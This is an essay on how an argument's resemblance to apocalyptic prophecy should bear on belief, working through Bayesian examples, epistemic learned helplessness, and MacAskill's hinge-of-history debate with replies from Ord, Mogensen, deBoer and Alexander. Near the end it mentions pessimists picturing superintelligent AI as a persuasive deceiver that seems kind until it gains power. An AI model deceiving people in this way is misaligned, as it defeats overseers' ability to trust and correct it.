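An argument's content makes the resemblance completely irrelevant only if the listener can check the premises, and few arguments meet that standard. When a scientist warns about a wheat fungus, for example, the listener can confirm in a greenhouse that it kills the common varieties, but he has only her opinion that breeders will need more than ten years to produce a resistant one. Suppose he would give that opinion a 60 per cent chance of being right if it came from someone with no tendency to predict disaster, and 30 per cent if it came from someone who always expects the worst. If her argument needs this premise, the resemblance can halve the support the argument gives to her conclusion, however good the greenhouse results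 are.

The listener also has to know that nobody selected the evidence to favour one side. Suppose the fungus spreads in 60 per cent of field trials if it is as dangerous as she says, and in 20 per cent if it is not. If she ran three trials and it spread in all of them, the likelihood ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If he started with a credence of 5 per cent, the share of warnings in the catalogue that came true, he should raise it to about 59 per cent. But suppose she ran twenty trials and showed him only three in which the fungus spread. The more dangerous fungus would almost certainly spread in at least three of twenty trials, and the less dangerous one would do so about 79 per cent of the time, so the ratio is about 1.3 and his credence should be about 6 per cent.

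Three trial reports look the same to a reader whether or not other trials were left out. If people who tell apocalyptic stories are more likely than others to leave out trials that disappointed them, an argument's resemblance to such a story helps the reader guess whether any are missing. If twenty trials were run, the resemblance stops mattering only when the reader has seen all of them.

Finally, the resemblance must not affect how reliably the reader judges the argument. If stories of ruin easily carry him away, his agreement is weaker evidence that the argument is sound than it would be for a paper on soil drainage. This requirement is the hardest to meet, because a person who has been carried away does not notice it.

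### Refusing to be persuaded

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in 2013, Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, as a young man. He found it obviously correct, then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after he read other crackpots, who were nearly as convincing as Velikovsky. Their theories could not all be true, since Noah's Flood cannot be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to accept what professors of archaeology told him. If someone now gives him a brilliant argument that they are wrong about the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but won't change his mind.

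He calls this *epistemic learned helplessness* and defends it with Bayes' rule. If false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, then finding an argument convincing has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should keep the credence he started with. The contradictory crackpots gave him a rough estimate of his false-positive rate, because anyone convinced by five incompatible theories has been fooled by at least four of them.

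Alexander trusts his own reasoning in most cases and uses the policy only for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks most other people should use it much more widely, because a clever talker could otherwise argue them into anything. He adds that people without it are more likely to become terrorists or believe in homeopathy, but that only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

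Cegłowski applies the policy to fears about AI. He says he is easily persuaded, and that after listening to a late-night radio programme about the paranormal he would sometimes stop his car under a street light, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He asks his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare. After an hour's conversation, their case seems ironclad. He calls judging it on its merits the inside view. The outside view considers only form and context, and on that view the visitors live in a remote compound, speak in unison and are plainly a cult. Cegłowski thinks this should make listeners hesitate even if they cannot find a flaw in the case. People who fear superintelligent AI are often very clever, so he sees their skill in argument as a further reason for caution.

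Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended Cegłowski's talk in June 2026. Cegłowski gives eleven objections to the argument itself, along with objections from the outside view. Several of the outside objections concern the belief's effects on the people who hold it, such as making them grandiose or manipulative. True beliefs can have bad effects on people too, so these objections hardly bear on whether AI is dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, makes this point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), saying that nobody should decide how much to spend on nuclear security by assessing Leo Szilard's temperament.

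Two of the outside objections do affect how confident a listener should be in the arguments. Cegłowski says the arguments appeal to religious instincts, which would mean that listeners accept them too easily. He also calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", because experiments could not test it with 2016 technology. MIRI accepted that this was a huge problem. When nobody can test the premises, listeners have to rely more on their own sense that the argument is sound, so it matters more how often that sense is wrong.

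### The reader's own error rate

Suppose a reader starts with a credence of 5 per cent in the wheat warning. He lacks the training to check the scientist's data, but her argument seems sound to him. If arguments seem sound to him 90 per cent of the time when their conclusions are true and 10 per cent when their conclusions are false, the likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 10 = 9. His odds rise from 5:95 to 45:95, and his credence rises to 45/140, or about 32 per cent.

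Now suppose apocalyptic stories excite him, and 30 per cent of the false ones seem sound to him. The ratio falls to 3, the odds to 15:95 and his credence to about 14 per cent. If 90 per cent of the false ones seemed sound, he would be in the position Alexander was in with ancient history, and his credence would stay at 5 per cent.

Resemblance therefore has a legitimate effect even on someone who has read the argument, but the size and direction of the effect depend on the reader. Some people find apocalyptic talk repellent. Suppose such a reader is convinced by only 30 per cent of true apocalyptic arguments and 2 per cent of false ones. She is then 15 times as likely to be convinced by a true one as by a false one, so if the wheat argument convinces her, her credence should rise from 5 per cent to about 44. If it leaves her unconvinced, her credence should fall only to about 3.6 per cent,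 because she would probably have been unconvinced even if the argument were true. Someone who has always thought doomsayers ridiculous should not treat his failure to be persuaded by them as strong evidence that they are wrong.

Introspection is a poor way to find this error rate, because the false arguments that convince a person don't feel false. The reader could ask a colleague to collect old arguments that predicted disasters, choosing cases where the outcome is known, and to remove names and dates so that he can't tell how they ended. If 5 of 50 false arguments seem sound to him, his error rate is about 10 per cent, though a sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate. He could also use evidence that doesn't depend on his judgement, such as a laboratory test of the fungus with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate and a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real danger. The test's error rate is the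 same whatever story the scientist tells. Either way, the ratio returns to 9 and his credence to 32 per cent, and he has no reason to lower it because the warning sounds apocalyptic.

### The price of never being persuaded

A person who refuses to be persuaded by strange arguments avoids being misled by the false ones, but also rejects the true ones. MIRI gives the example of the Wright brothers. Many people before them had wrongly believed they could fly, so a gambler relying on that record would have bet against the brothers and lost. MIRI also imagines the agronomist Norman Borlaug predicting that he would save a billion lives. A critic could have replied that almost nobody in history had done anything of the kind, but the critic could have said the same to a fraud just as easily.

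These examples rest on the general claim that a useful argument is more likely to work when its conclusion is true. MIRI illustrates this with two clowns, one who says that 2 + 2 = 4 and one who says that 2 + 2 = 5. A critic can insult either clown just as easily, but can show only that the second clown's statement implies 0 = 1.

Arithmetic is an easy example because nearly everyone can check it and almost nobody gets it wrong. Cegłowski doubts long arguments that the listener has no reliable way to check. MIRI also picked the Wright brothers and Borlaug because they succeeded, so these cases show that a policy of refusal has a downside, but not how large it is.

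Using the earlier numbers, suppose that 50 of 1,000 apocalyptic warnings are true and 950 are false. A person who refuses to be persuaded accepts none of the false warnings but misses all 50 true ones. The excitable reader, who judges 90 per cent of the true warnings and 30 per cent of the false ones to be sound, accepts 45 true warnings and 285 false ones. Which approach is better depends, as it did for the tenant, on the stakes and the burden of precautions.

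When an argument convinces him, he could also ask someone better qualified to assess it. Suppose he passes on the 330 warnings that seem sound to a specialist who accepts 90 per cent of true warnings and 10 per cent of false ones, and whose mistakes are independent of his. She would accept about 40 of the true warnings and 28 or 29 of the false ones. Nearly 60 per cent of the warnings she accepts would be true, compared with 14 per cent of the original 330. He can keep Alexander's defence against acting on a strange argument and still make sure that someone examines it. The gain would be smaller if the same stories also excited the specialist, because she would then tend to make the same mistakes as him.

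### Whether a verdict replaces the evidence

The calculations for the excitable reader used only the fact that the argument seemed sound to him. But a reader who has worked through the field trials also has the trials themselves as evidence. In *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, Weatherson (2009) asks how a rational person's judgment that a claim is true combines with the evidence on which it is based.

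A person's judgement looks like evidence, because other people who trusted her would treat it as evidence. But if she counted both her judgement and the evidence behind it, she would be counting the same thing twice, and it would be odd for her to ignore evidence she has. One solution is that her judgement screens off the evidence, so that once she has made the judgement, it is all she has to go on. Another is that the evidence screens off the judgement. Weatherson thinks the first view is false, and that several well-known positions depend on it.

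Adam Elga thinks that when two equally able people study the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, neither may argue "The evidence favours my side, so you must have made a mistake." Weatherson sees nothing wrong with that reasoning if the person has read the evidence correctly, unless her verdict has somehow replaced the evidence. He makes a similar reply to Roger White, who compared weighing evidence that rational people interpret in opposite ways with taking a pill that produces a true belief half the time. Weatherson answers that someone who has weighed the evidence, unlike someone who took the pill, can defend her belief against challenges and say what would make her give it up.

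Alexander's policy depends on something close to the view that Weatherson rejects, because it treats being convinced as the only thing the reader gained from reading. If Weatherson is right, a reader who has understood the trials correctly may be entitled to a credence well above 14 per cent, because the trials support it whatever his history with other stories. But a reader who had misunderstood the trials would claim the same entitlement. Weatherson's point therefore helps most when the reader can set out the trial results for other people to check, and helps little when he has only the impression that the argument is coherent.

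In *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, Miriam Schoenfield explores how far a person can treat her own reasoning like a thermometer. She describes a cargo pilot flying from London to Philadelphia whose employer asks whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. At first the pilot thinks the chance is 50 per cent. She studies the dials, reasons about them and becomes confident that she has enough. Ground control then tells her that she has been short of oxygen, and that pilots in that state are no better than chance at this kind of reasoning, although everything seems normal to them. Many philosophers think that her credence should return to about 50 per cent, even if she reasoned perfectly.

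If the pilot's reasoning is an instrument, this verdict follows from Bayes' rule. Let *p* be her credence before the instrument gives a reading, and *r* the chance that the reading is correct. After a reading in favour of the claim, her credence should be:

**p × r ÷ [p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)]**

When *r* is 0.5, the formula gives *p*, so a useless instrument does not change her estimate. When *p* is 0.05 and *r* is 0.9, the formula gives 32 per cent, the same as for the reader who is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

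Schoenfield finds that the approach fails if the pilot's doubt is about what it is rational to believe. The instrument's reading would then be "These dials make it rational to be confident about the fuel." The news about oxygen can bring her back to 50 per cent only if she began with a 50 per cent credence that the dials support this conclusion rather than the opposite one. But someone that unsure of what the dials support should also be unsure about the fuel if she has only the dials to go on. It follows that the dials support either conclusion only when combined with her judgement. Her judgement, however, was that the dials alone support one of them, so a pilot who had thought this through would know that her own instrument's reading was false.

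Schoenfield sketches a repair. She distinguishes the answer the pilot would give at once from the conclusion the pilot would reach after careful thought. The pilot can ask what that conclusion would be, treat it as an expert's opinion, and stop trusting the expert when she hears about the oxygen. Her doubt is then about how reliable a process is, not about what rationality requires.

The reader of the wheat argument can use the 14 per cent figure in the same way. It measures how often apocalyptic arguments that seem sound to him have true conclusions, which he can investigate by testing himself. He can't learn from it what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the field trials.

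### Counting the resemblance once

As in the burnt toast example, a reader who starts from the record of apocalyptic warnings has already allowed for the resemblance. Suppose that 20 per cent of all large scientific warnings come true, but only 5 per cent of those that resemble prophecies. Going from 20 to 5 per cent multiplies the odds by about 0.21. If the reader starts at 5 per cent and then makes the same reduction again because the warning sounds apocalyptic, his credence falls to about 1.1 per cent. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 3 would then raise it to only about 3 per cent, instead of the correct 14 per cent.

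Using a higher error rate for apocalyptic stories is not double counting, even though the resemblance is also the reason for the 5 per cent figure. That figure is the share of such warnings that come true, while the 30 per cent figure is how often a false one convinces him. Either could change without the other, since his excitement might fade while prophets stayed wrong just as often.

Believers can make the opposite mistake. Suppose the reader compiles his catalogue only from warnings whose arguments once seemed sound to him. About 14 per cent of those came true, and that figure already accounts for the arguments being convincing. If he multiplies the odds by 3 again because the wheat argument is convincing too, he gets 32 per cent, which greatly overstates how hard he is to fool.

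The base rate still matters when a measurement has a fixed error rate. With a likelihood ratio of 9, a positive result moves a reader who starts at 5 per cent to 32 per cent, and one who starts at 20 per cent to 69 per cent. Weatherson's definition of screening allows for this because it is relative to what a person already knows. Once the base rate is part of that background, the measurement screens off the resemblance, and the reader doesn't need to adjust for the resemblance again. Only a far more accurate test could make the starting point unimportant. If the laboratory test gave a false alarm once in 10,000 times, its likelihood ratio would be 9,000, and a positive result would leave both readers more than 99 per cent sure that the danger was real.

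## Weighing the improbability of living at the decisive time

If people start with very different credences, a test with a modest likelihood ratio will still leave them far apart. Choosing a starting credence is especially hard for the claim that AI makes the present era decisive for the whole future, because the future may contain a vast number of other eras.

In 2011 the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He thought that if humanity acted wisely over the next few centuries, it would survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy. The *hinge of history hypothesis* is the claim that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live. Parfit asserted it without argument. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), William MacAskill, who helped to found effective altruism, argues that the hypothesis is very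 unlikely to be true. He wanted to know whether people who care about the distant future should spend their money now or invest it for their successors.

MacAskill describes two views on which the hypothesis could be true. On the "time of perils" view, technology has made human extinction unusually likely, and the danger will fall once people grow wiser or settle other planets. On the "value lock-in" view, some technology will soon let whoever holds power impose their values on the future indefinitely. He associates this second view with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who expect the technology to be an AI far more intelligent than humans.

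MacAskill defines a person's influence as how much good they could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly rather than investing it. Under this definition, a hunter-gatherer who had a chance to shape the whole future, but no way of knowing it, would not count as influential. MacAskill tests the hypothesis that people today are among the most influential ever, perhaps in the top million, out of an astronomical number of people.

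### The starting odds

Before considering any evidence of how funny anyone is, a person in Scotland should put their chance of being among its 100 funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million. MacAskill uses this example to explain Bostrom's *self-sampling assumption*, the principle that people should start by treating themselves as a random draw from everyone who ever lives. By the same reasoning, a person's starting credence that they are among the million most influential people ever should be one million divided by the total number of people who ever live.

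That number could be enormous. The Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years, which is long enough for 10,000 trillion more people even if only a billion live in each century. If people settled one in a thousand of the galaxy's stars, there could be a trillion trillion people. The starting credence would then be about the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. MacAskill's argument also works with much smaller numbers. With only 100 trillion people, the starting credence is 1 in 100 million.

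Raising that to 1 in 10 takes a likelihood ratio of about 11 million, because the odds must rise from about 1:100 million to 1:9. MacAskill rounds this to 10 million and calls it a Bayes factor. (His footnote defines the Bayes factor as the odds after the evidence, but his calculation works only with the likelihood ratio.) A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a ratio of about 3. The arguments for the hinge are informal, are mostly not based on data or well-understood mechanisms, and have had little criticism from outsiders. MacAskill can't see why they should carry three million times as much weight as the trial.

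Choosing the top million makes a large difference to the arithmetic, though he says that not much depends on it. The chance of being among the most influential 8 billion people, about as many as are alive now, is 1 in 12,500, and a ratio of about 1,400 would raise that to 1 in 10. This is still a lot of evidence. The larger group is closer to what Parfit had in mind, since he was writing about a period, not a million individuals.

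### Why the belief is "fishy"

Ordinary evidence can overcome very low starting odds. Any exact order of a shuffled pack of 52 cards has a chance of about 1 in 10^68, but an onlooker who sees the cards laid out should still believe what she sees. MacAskill thinks the hinge hypothesis has a worse problem, which he calls being "fishy". If the cards come out perfectly sorted by suit and rank, the onlooker should suspect that nobody shuffled them, even if she had been fairly sure that somebody had, because an unshuffled pack could easily produce that order. A jumbled order gives her no such reason for suspicion, because no other plausible explanation makes that particular order likely.

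When people think that they live at the hinge of history, the equivalent of the unshuffled pack is poor reasoning. MacAskill's argument is an inequality, in which ≫ means "is much greater than":

**P(poor reasoning) × P(seems like the hinge given poor reasoning) ≫ P(correct reasoning) × P(seems like the hinge given correct reasoning)**

This is a debunking argument, but it relies only on a general tendency to make this mistake, not on a diagnosis of any particular believer. MacAskill suggests two reasons to expect such a tendency. First, present events are more vivid than past events, which people take for granted, or future ones, which involve technologies nobody has seen. Second, people who want more done to prevent extinction, among whom he includes himself and Parfit, have a motive to think the danger is high and may collect arguments for that conclusion instead of testing it.

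MacAskill doesn't put numbers into the inequality. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a person is reasoning poorly about such questions, and that poor reasoning leads to belief in the hinge 5 per cent of the time. The left-hand side is then 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. Suppose also that a person who reasons correctly believes in the hinge if and only if it is real. If the starting credence is 1 in 100,000, the right-hand side is 0.7 × 0.00001 = 0.000007, so belief in the hinge is about 2,100 times more likely to come from poor reasoning than from correct reasoning.

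If the starting credence is 1 in 20, the right-hand side becomes 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. Insight is now more likely than error, at 0.035 ÷ 0.050, or 70 per cent, even though the person's reasoning is no better than before.

Better reasoning has much less effect. If the chance of poor reasoning were only 10 per cent, and it produced the belief only 1 per cent of the time, error would still be about 110 times more likely than insight for someone who started at 1 in 100,000. The result therefore depends mostly on the starting credence. The inequality already includes the improbability of the hinge, so fishiness is not a reason to lower the credence a second time. The possibility of poor reasoning adds only a false-positive rate, which is 1.5 per cent in the original example.

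### Eras that seemed decisive

MacAskill had estimated this rate from history in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, a version of the argument he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2019. He assumed that people living at the most influential time would certainly see apparent evidence of it, and asked how often people at other times would see such evidence too. If people saw it in only one of the last 100 centuries, the false-positive rate would be about 1 per cent and the likelihood ratio at most 100. Seeing such evidence would then raise a credence of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000.

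He considers 1 per cent a conservative estimate because many periods might have seemed decisive. His list includes the birth of Christ and early Christianity, the times of Moses, Buddha and Muhammad, the Reformation, the colonial period, the start of the Industrial Revolution and the two world wars. If ten of the 100 centuries seemed decisive, the ratio is at most 10.

MacAskill later found a clear example in ancient China. The philosopher Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states without delay, telling him, "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages." The ruler did unify China, but his dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later. Li Si also wanted him to go to war, so he had a reason to call the moment unique whether or not it was.

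Li Si made the claim himself, but the list in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* consists of events, not recorded beliefs. MacAskill says only that people in those periods might have thought they were at the hinge if they had considered the question. The colonial period and the Second World War also appear in the same post's list of times that may really have been unusually influential. Someone who believed in 1940 that the war's outcome would shape the next few centuries may have been right about that, and wrong only if they thought no later time would matter more.

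The limit of 100 also applies only when the evidence is that one's own era seems decisive. Evidence unlike anything people had in earlier centuries could have a false-positive rate much lower than 1 per cent, so the evidence about AI needs its own assessment. MacAskill gives examples of technologies that people wrongly feared, such as trains, bicycles and genetically modified crops, but these don't establish the rate. He calls them anecdotes and would like someone to count how often people overreact and underreact to new technologies.

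### A prior that favours early times

The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* that MacAskill's argument depends mostly on its low prior probability that we live at that time. Ord agreed that the evidence probably couldn't overcome such a low prior, but thought the prior should be much higher. Some events, such as humanity dying out or somebody locking in their values for good, can happen only once, so the chance that such an event first happens in a given century should shrink the further away that century is.

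To illustrate, Ord used Laplace's rule. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries without such an event, so the rule gives this century a chance of about 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers to measure history in lives instead of years. He estimates that about a twentieth of all people who have ever lived are alive now, which makes the coming century about a twentieth of human history so far and raises the chance to about 1 in 20. A variant of the rule that he likes better gives 1 in 40.

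A likelihood ratio of 100 raises a credence of 1 in 20 to 84 per cent, and a ratio of 10 raises it to 34 per cent. Even someone who gives Ord's prior only a one in ten chance of being right, and otherwise starts near 1 in 100,000, should begin at about 1 in 200. A ratio of 100 would then raise their credence to about 33 per cent.

MacAskill answered that Ord's prior gives wrong answers for other superlatives. The first person who ever lived would have to give herself a 50 per cent chance of being the strongest person in history, even if she knew that billions would follow. The result also depends on whether counting starts with the first mammals, the first humans or the first computers. If only three people ever lived, their chances of being the most influential would add up to three-quarters instead of one. In his chapter, MacAskill adds that Ord's prior would have predicted that the most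 influential people very likely lived in the past.

Another comment on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* suggests why the two philosophers disagree. It compares the first year in which anyone was named Steve with the year that has the most Steves. A first is likely to come fairly early, but a maximum could come much later. Ord replied that he would use his rule for a superlative only where an event at one time rules out the same event later, or where nobody knows how many people there will be. A permanent lock-in of values would rule out any later one, so a prior like Ord's suits the question of whether AI will lock in values this century better than a prior that treats us as a random draw from everyone who will ever live.

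His figure of 1 in 20 is still not a credence in the hinge hypothesis. People who live through a lock-in may be unable to affect it, in which case they would not be influential by MacAskill's definition. If they had an even chance of being able to affect it, the figure would fall to 1 in 40. Laplace's rule also treats the event as equally possible in every period. Nobody could have built an AI in the Stone Age, so the lack of an AI takeover then is almost no evidence about the chance of one now.

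### Whether a hinge requires a long future

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that MacAskill has changed the claim. MacAskill's hypothesis includes a vast future population, whereas Parfit called this period a hinge because humanity's survival was in doubt. On MacAskill's version, someone who learned that they lived at the hinge would also learn that humanity would last for a very long time, so they would have no urgent reason to prevent its extinction.

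This definition limits the argument's use against warnings. If AI kills everyone this century, there will be no vast future and MacAskill's hypothesis will be false, so a low credence in the hypothesis is compatible with a high credence in extinction. The argument has more force against people who also think humanity has a fair chance of surviving. Someone might give survival an 80 per cent chance and be sure that, if humanity fills the galaxy, people alive now will have been decisive. That person must also give the hypothesis a high credence, unless they think survival would probably lead to a small future.

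Mogensen considers a repair, on which the hypothesis says only that the *expected* future population is astronomical. The expected population is the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. But changing the claim in this way also changes the prior. If *N* is the number of people still to come, counting those alive now, in millions, it is tempting to take the average of *N* and divide 1 by it. The self-sampling assumption instead requires working out 1 ÷ *N* for each possible future and then averaging the results:

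**prior = E(1/N), not 1/E(N)**

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, and a 90 per cent chance that a trillion trillion people follow. Dividing a million by the probability-weighted average number of people gives each person a prior of about 1 in a million trillion of being among the million most influential. But if the present generation is the last, each member has a 1 in 7,700 chance of being in that group. The correct prior is therefore at least one-tenth of that, or 1 in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times higher than the first estimate.

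A likelihood ratio of 100 would raise 1 in 77,000 to only about 1 in 770. The figure stays low because it concerns a million individuals. If we compare whole generations instead, the same 10 per cent chance that ours is the last gives at least a 10 per cent chance that no later generation will be more influential. But that is partly because there may be no later generation, which doesn't show that anyone now can do much good. The 10 per cent is also an estimate of present dangers, and a critic who thinks people exaggerate those dangers would want evidence for it.

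Comparing people alive today with everyone in the past would restore some of the improbability. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the chance of being among the most influential million so far is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen points out that this comparison doesn't help anyone decide whether to save, because nobody can send money to the past. MacAskill also believes people today are more influential than any earlier generation, so he already accepts that they hold one improbable position.

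MacAskill's argument for that belief doesn't depend on the prior. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, regarded slavery as natural and didn't know how long humanity might last. MacAskill would rather such a person had passed their resources on to the present than tried to improve the distant future. He thinks influence has risen even since 1970, because scientists have developed the idea of nuclear winter and philosophers have begun to study population ethics seriously. If knowledge keeps growing, future people should be able to do more good with the same resources than people can today.

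Mogensen replies that this argument depends on a clear line between direct spending and investment, which MacAskill doesn't draw. Recruiting more altruists counts as investment, but shaping a society's values through a religion seems to count as direct spending. The historical comparison also leaves out how much good people could have done by investing. If the returns from both have risen together, the rise in one is no reason to prefer the other. Growing knowledge also doesn't help if a lock-in comes first, because later people would know better but could no longer change anything.

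### DeBoer, Alexander and the length of history

Freddie deBoer made a simpler version of the argument in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), proposing that commentators should assume they do not live in a particularly important time. The name comes from the principle in cosmology that the Earth has no privileged position. DeBoer assumed that human existence will last 300,000 years and calculated that a hundred-year life covers 0.33 per cent of it (the correct figure is 0.033 per cent). He concluded that claiming to live at a special time requires extraordinary evidence, and suggested that people who make the claim may do so because they need to feel important.

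Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that deBoer's reasoning fails for events that have already happened. He thinks humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, during a Soviet false alarm about a missile attack, and deBoer was alive then. By deBoer's arithmetic, his being alive at that time should have been an astonishing coincidence. But people in earlier periods, such as the Stone Age, had no nuclear missiles, which makes the coincidence much less surprising.

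Alexander says that the right starting credence depends on how an event is distributed:

- Asteroid strikes are spread evenly over years, so the chance that the largest one in 300,000 years falls within a given century is about 0.03 per cent.
- Great playwrights are spread over people. About 7 per cent of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so that is roughly the chance that the greatest playwright so far is alive.
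- Great inventions are spread over technological and economic progress. Alexander estimates a 15 per cent chance that the most important one so far came during deBoer's lifetime.

He then considers a change as large as the rise of agriculture or the Industrial Revolution. There have been two such changes, so he doubles his 15 per cent and gets about a 30 per cent chance of another within a lifetime. He is much less sure about an apocalypse, and suggests 7 per cent only as a guess.

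These figures are a good answer to deBoer, but they don't settle the dispute with MacAskill. The 15 per cent concerns the most important invention *so far*, and the most important one ever may come thousands of years from now. A third change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution might also leave later generations with plenty to decide.

MacAskill accepts that rapid progress is the best reason to think the present is unusual. If the world economy grew by even 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support 10^19 times the world's present output. Such growth can't last, so periods like this one must be rare. He says that someone who thinks it only 10 per cent likely that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth should think it at least 10 per cent likely that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. Dividing that 10 per cent evenly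 among 100 centuries gives 0.1 per cent for this one. In 2019, after considering general arguments of this kind, MacAskill put his own credence for this century between 0.1 and 1 per cent.

Alexander also warns against holding on to a prior once there is evidence to examine. The chance of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05 per cent, but a baby who could see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that number. MacAskill could agree, since he says the same about the jumbled cards. The sign is good evidence because hardly anybody sees it from a maternity ward in another city. If people in many centuries have felt that they lived at a decisive time, the feeling is much weaker evidence than the sign.

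DeBoer returned to the dispute in 2025 and described his view as a "gentle suggestion" that people should distrust the impulse to think their own time is the most important. In that form, his objection is about the belief's psychological origin and doesn't depend on the 300,000-year figure.

### MacAskill's later view

MacAskill has since become much less sceptical. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he co-wrote, says there is a "serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within ten years. It argues that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Governments would then face what the paper calls "forks in the road of human progress": hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. They would have far less time to make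 these decisions than their institutions are used to.

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill explained why he had changed his mind. He had earlier argued from the outside view, which means expecting broad trends to continue. Taking the inside view means looking at how a particular process works, even if this implies that those trends will break. Since writing the post, he had informally compared predictions made each way, and thought that some people using the inside view had done consistently better. His examples were the early spread of COVID-19, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and progress in AI. He acknowledged that superforecasters do not share many of his current views.

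If those examples count as four successes in four attempts, Laplace's rule gives the next forecast of this kind a 5 in 6 chance of being right. This estimate is generous because MacAskill picked the examples from memory, and none of them tested a claim about permanent effects. If the chance of poor reasoning in his inequality is 1 in 6 instead of 30 per cent, error is still 1,000 times more likely than insight for someone who starts with a credence of 1 in 100,000. For someone who starts at 1 in 20, the probability of insight is 83 per cent. Greater trust in the inside view therefore can't justify much confidence that we live at the hinge of history unless the starting credence is also higher, the claim is more modest, or the new evidence is much harder to misinterpret.

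In his chapter, MacAskill had already considered a more modest claim, which compares people today only with those of the next 1,000 years, since it may be impossible to pass resources on any further. This century would then start with a 1 in 10 chance of being the most influential of the ten, and a likelihood ratio of 100 would raise that to 92 per cent. MacAskill still thought this claim unlikely, because fast growth and life on a single planet could make any of the next few centuries as influential as the present one.

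The evidence has changed too. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that AI systems now do fairly well on tests of machine-learning research, and that researchers have documented rapid growth in computing power and efficiency. He added that investment in AI is rising from a tiny share of the economy to a large one. Such a rise can happen only once, so he expects the next five or ten years to bring unusually fast progress. This reason for calling the period special doesn't depend on how it feels to live in it, but it doesn't rule out a more influential period later.

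Someone deciding whether to work on AI risk may not need to know how our time compares with later periods. Even in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill thought it plausible that altruists should put significant resources into what would be best if the hinge hypothesis were true, whether their credence in it was 30 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The comparison matters more to someone deciding how much to spend now and how much to save for their successors.

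## Comparing the case for AI as decisive with failed prophecies

MacAskill's low prior counts against any claim that the present is decisive. The objection from resemblance concerns the particular story that people tell about AI, and its strongest statement comes from Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion. In *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008), he identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought:

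- People feel alienated in the present world.
- They long for a heavenly new world.
- They expect to receive purified bodies so that they can live in it.

Geraci finds all three in popular science books about robotics and AI. In these books, the human body alienates people because it learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. Heaven is a virtual world of intelligent machines, and people enter it by copying their minds into computers. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add that the order of events is also similar. Some Christians expect Jesus to reign on Earth for a thousand years before God destroys it and creates the New Jerusalem. In the AI version, technology makes a paradise on Earth before machines replace biological life.

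Geraci focuses mainly on the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010), he describes how both expected computers to bring back the dead by simulating them and thought the outcome inevitable, much as the ancient writers thought God had fixed it in advance. He also includes Marvin Minsky, Kevin Warwick, Hugo de Garis and, to a lesser extent, David Levy. Some of them fit the comparison less closely. Warwick expected people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies, and Levy did not say exactly what would become of people. In his 2010 book, quoted in a review by Prisco (2010), Geraci calls the promises "almost identical" to those of the Jewish and Christian traditions.

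But they are promises made by optimists, like the utopia in Thelot's six stages. Geraci's three elements describe Kurzweil's views well but fit Yudkowsky's poorly.

Geraci also wrote in 2010 that these ideas shape public debate whether or not they are plausible, so he was not yet using the likeness to show that they are false. He came closer to that in his 2018 essay *Engineering Prophecies*, where he argued that no apocalyptic vision has come true, so there is little reason to believe the latest one. He granted that Moravec and Kurzweil have a better case than someone who reports a vision in the night, because anyone can measure progress in computing. But he doubted that exponential growth could last, and he saw a huge gap between godlike machines and the program Kurzweil's team was then building at Google to suggest quick replies to emails. That gap was a good reason for doubt in 2018,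 but people can measure it again, and the result in 2026 is different.

Thelot extends the comparison to the pessimists, casting superintelligent AI as the Antichrist, a persuasive deceiver who appears kind until he has power. This likeness is real. But he also writes that in both stories the cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise", which does not describe the pessimists, because they want to prevent it.

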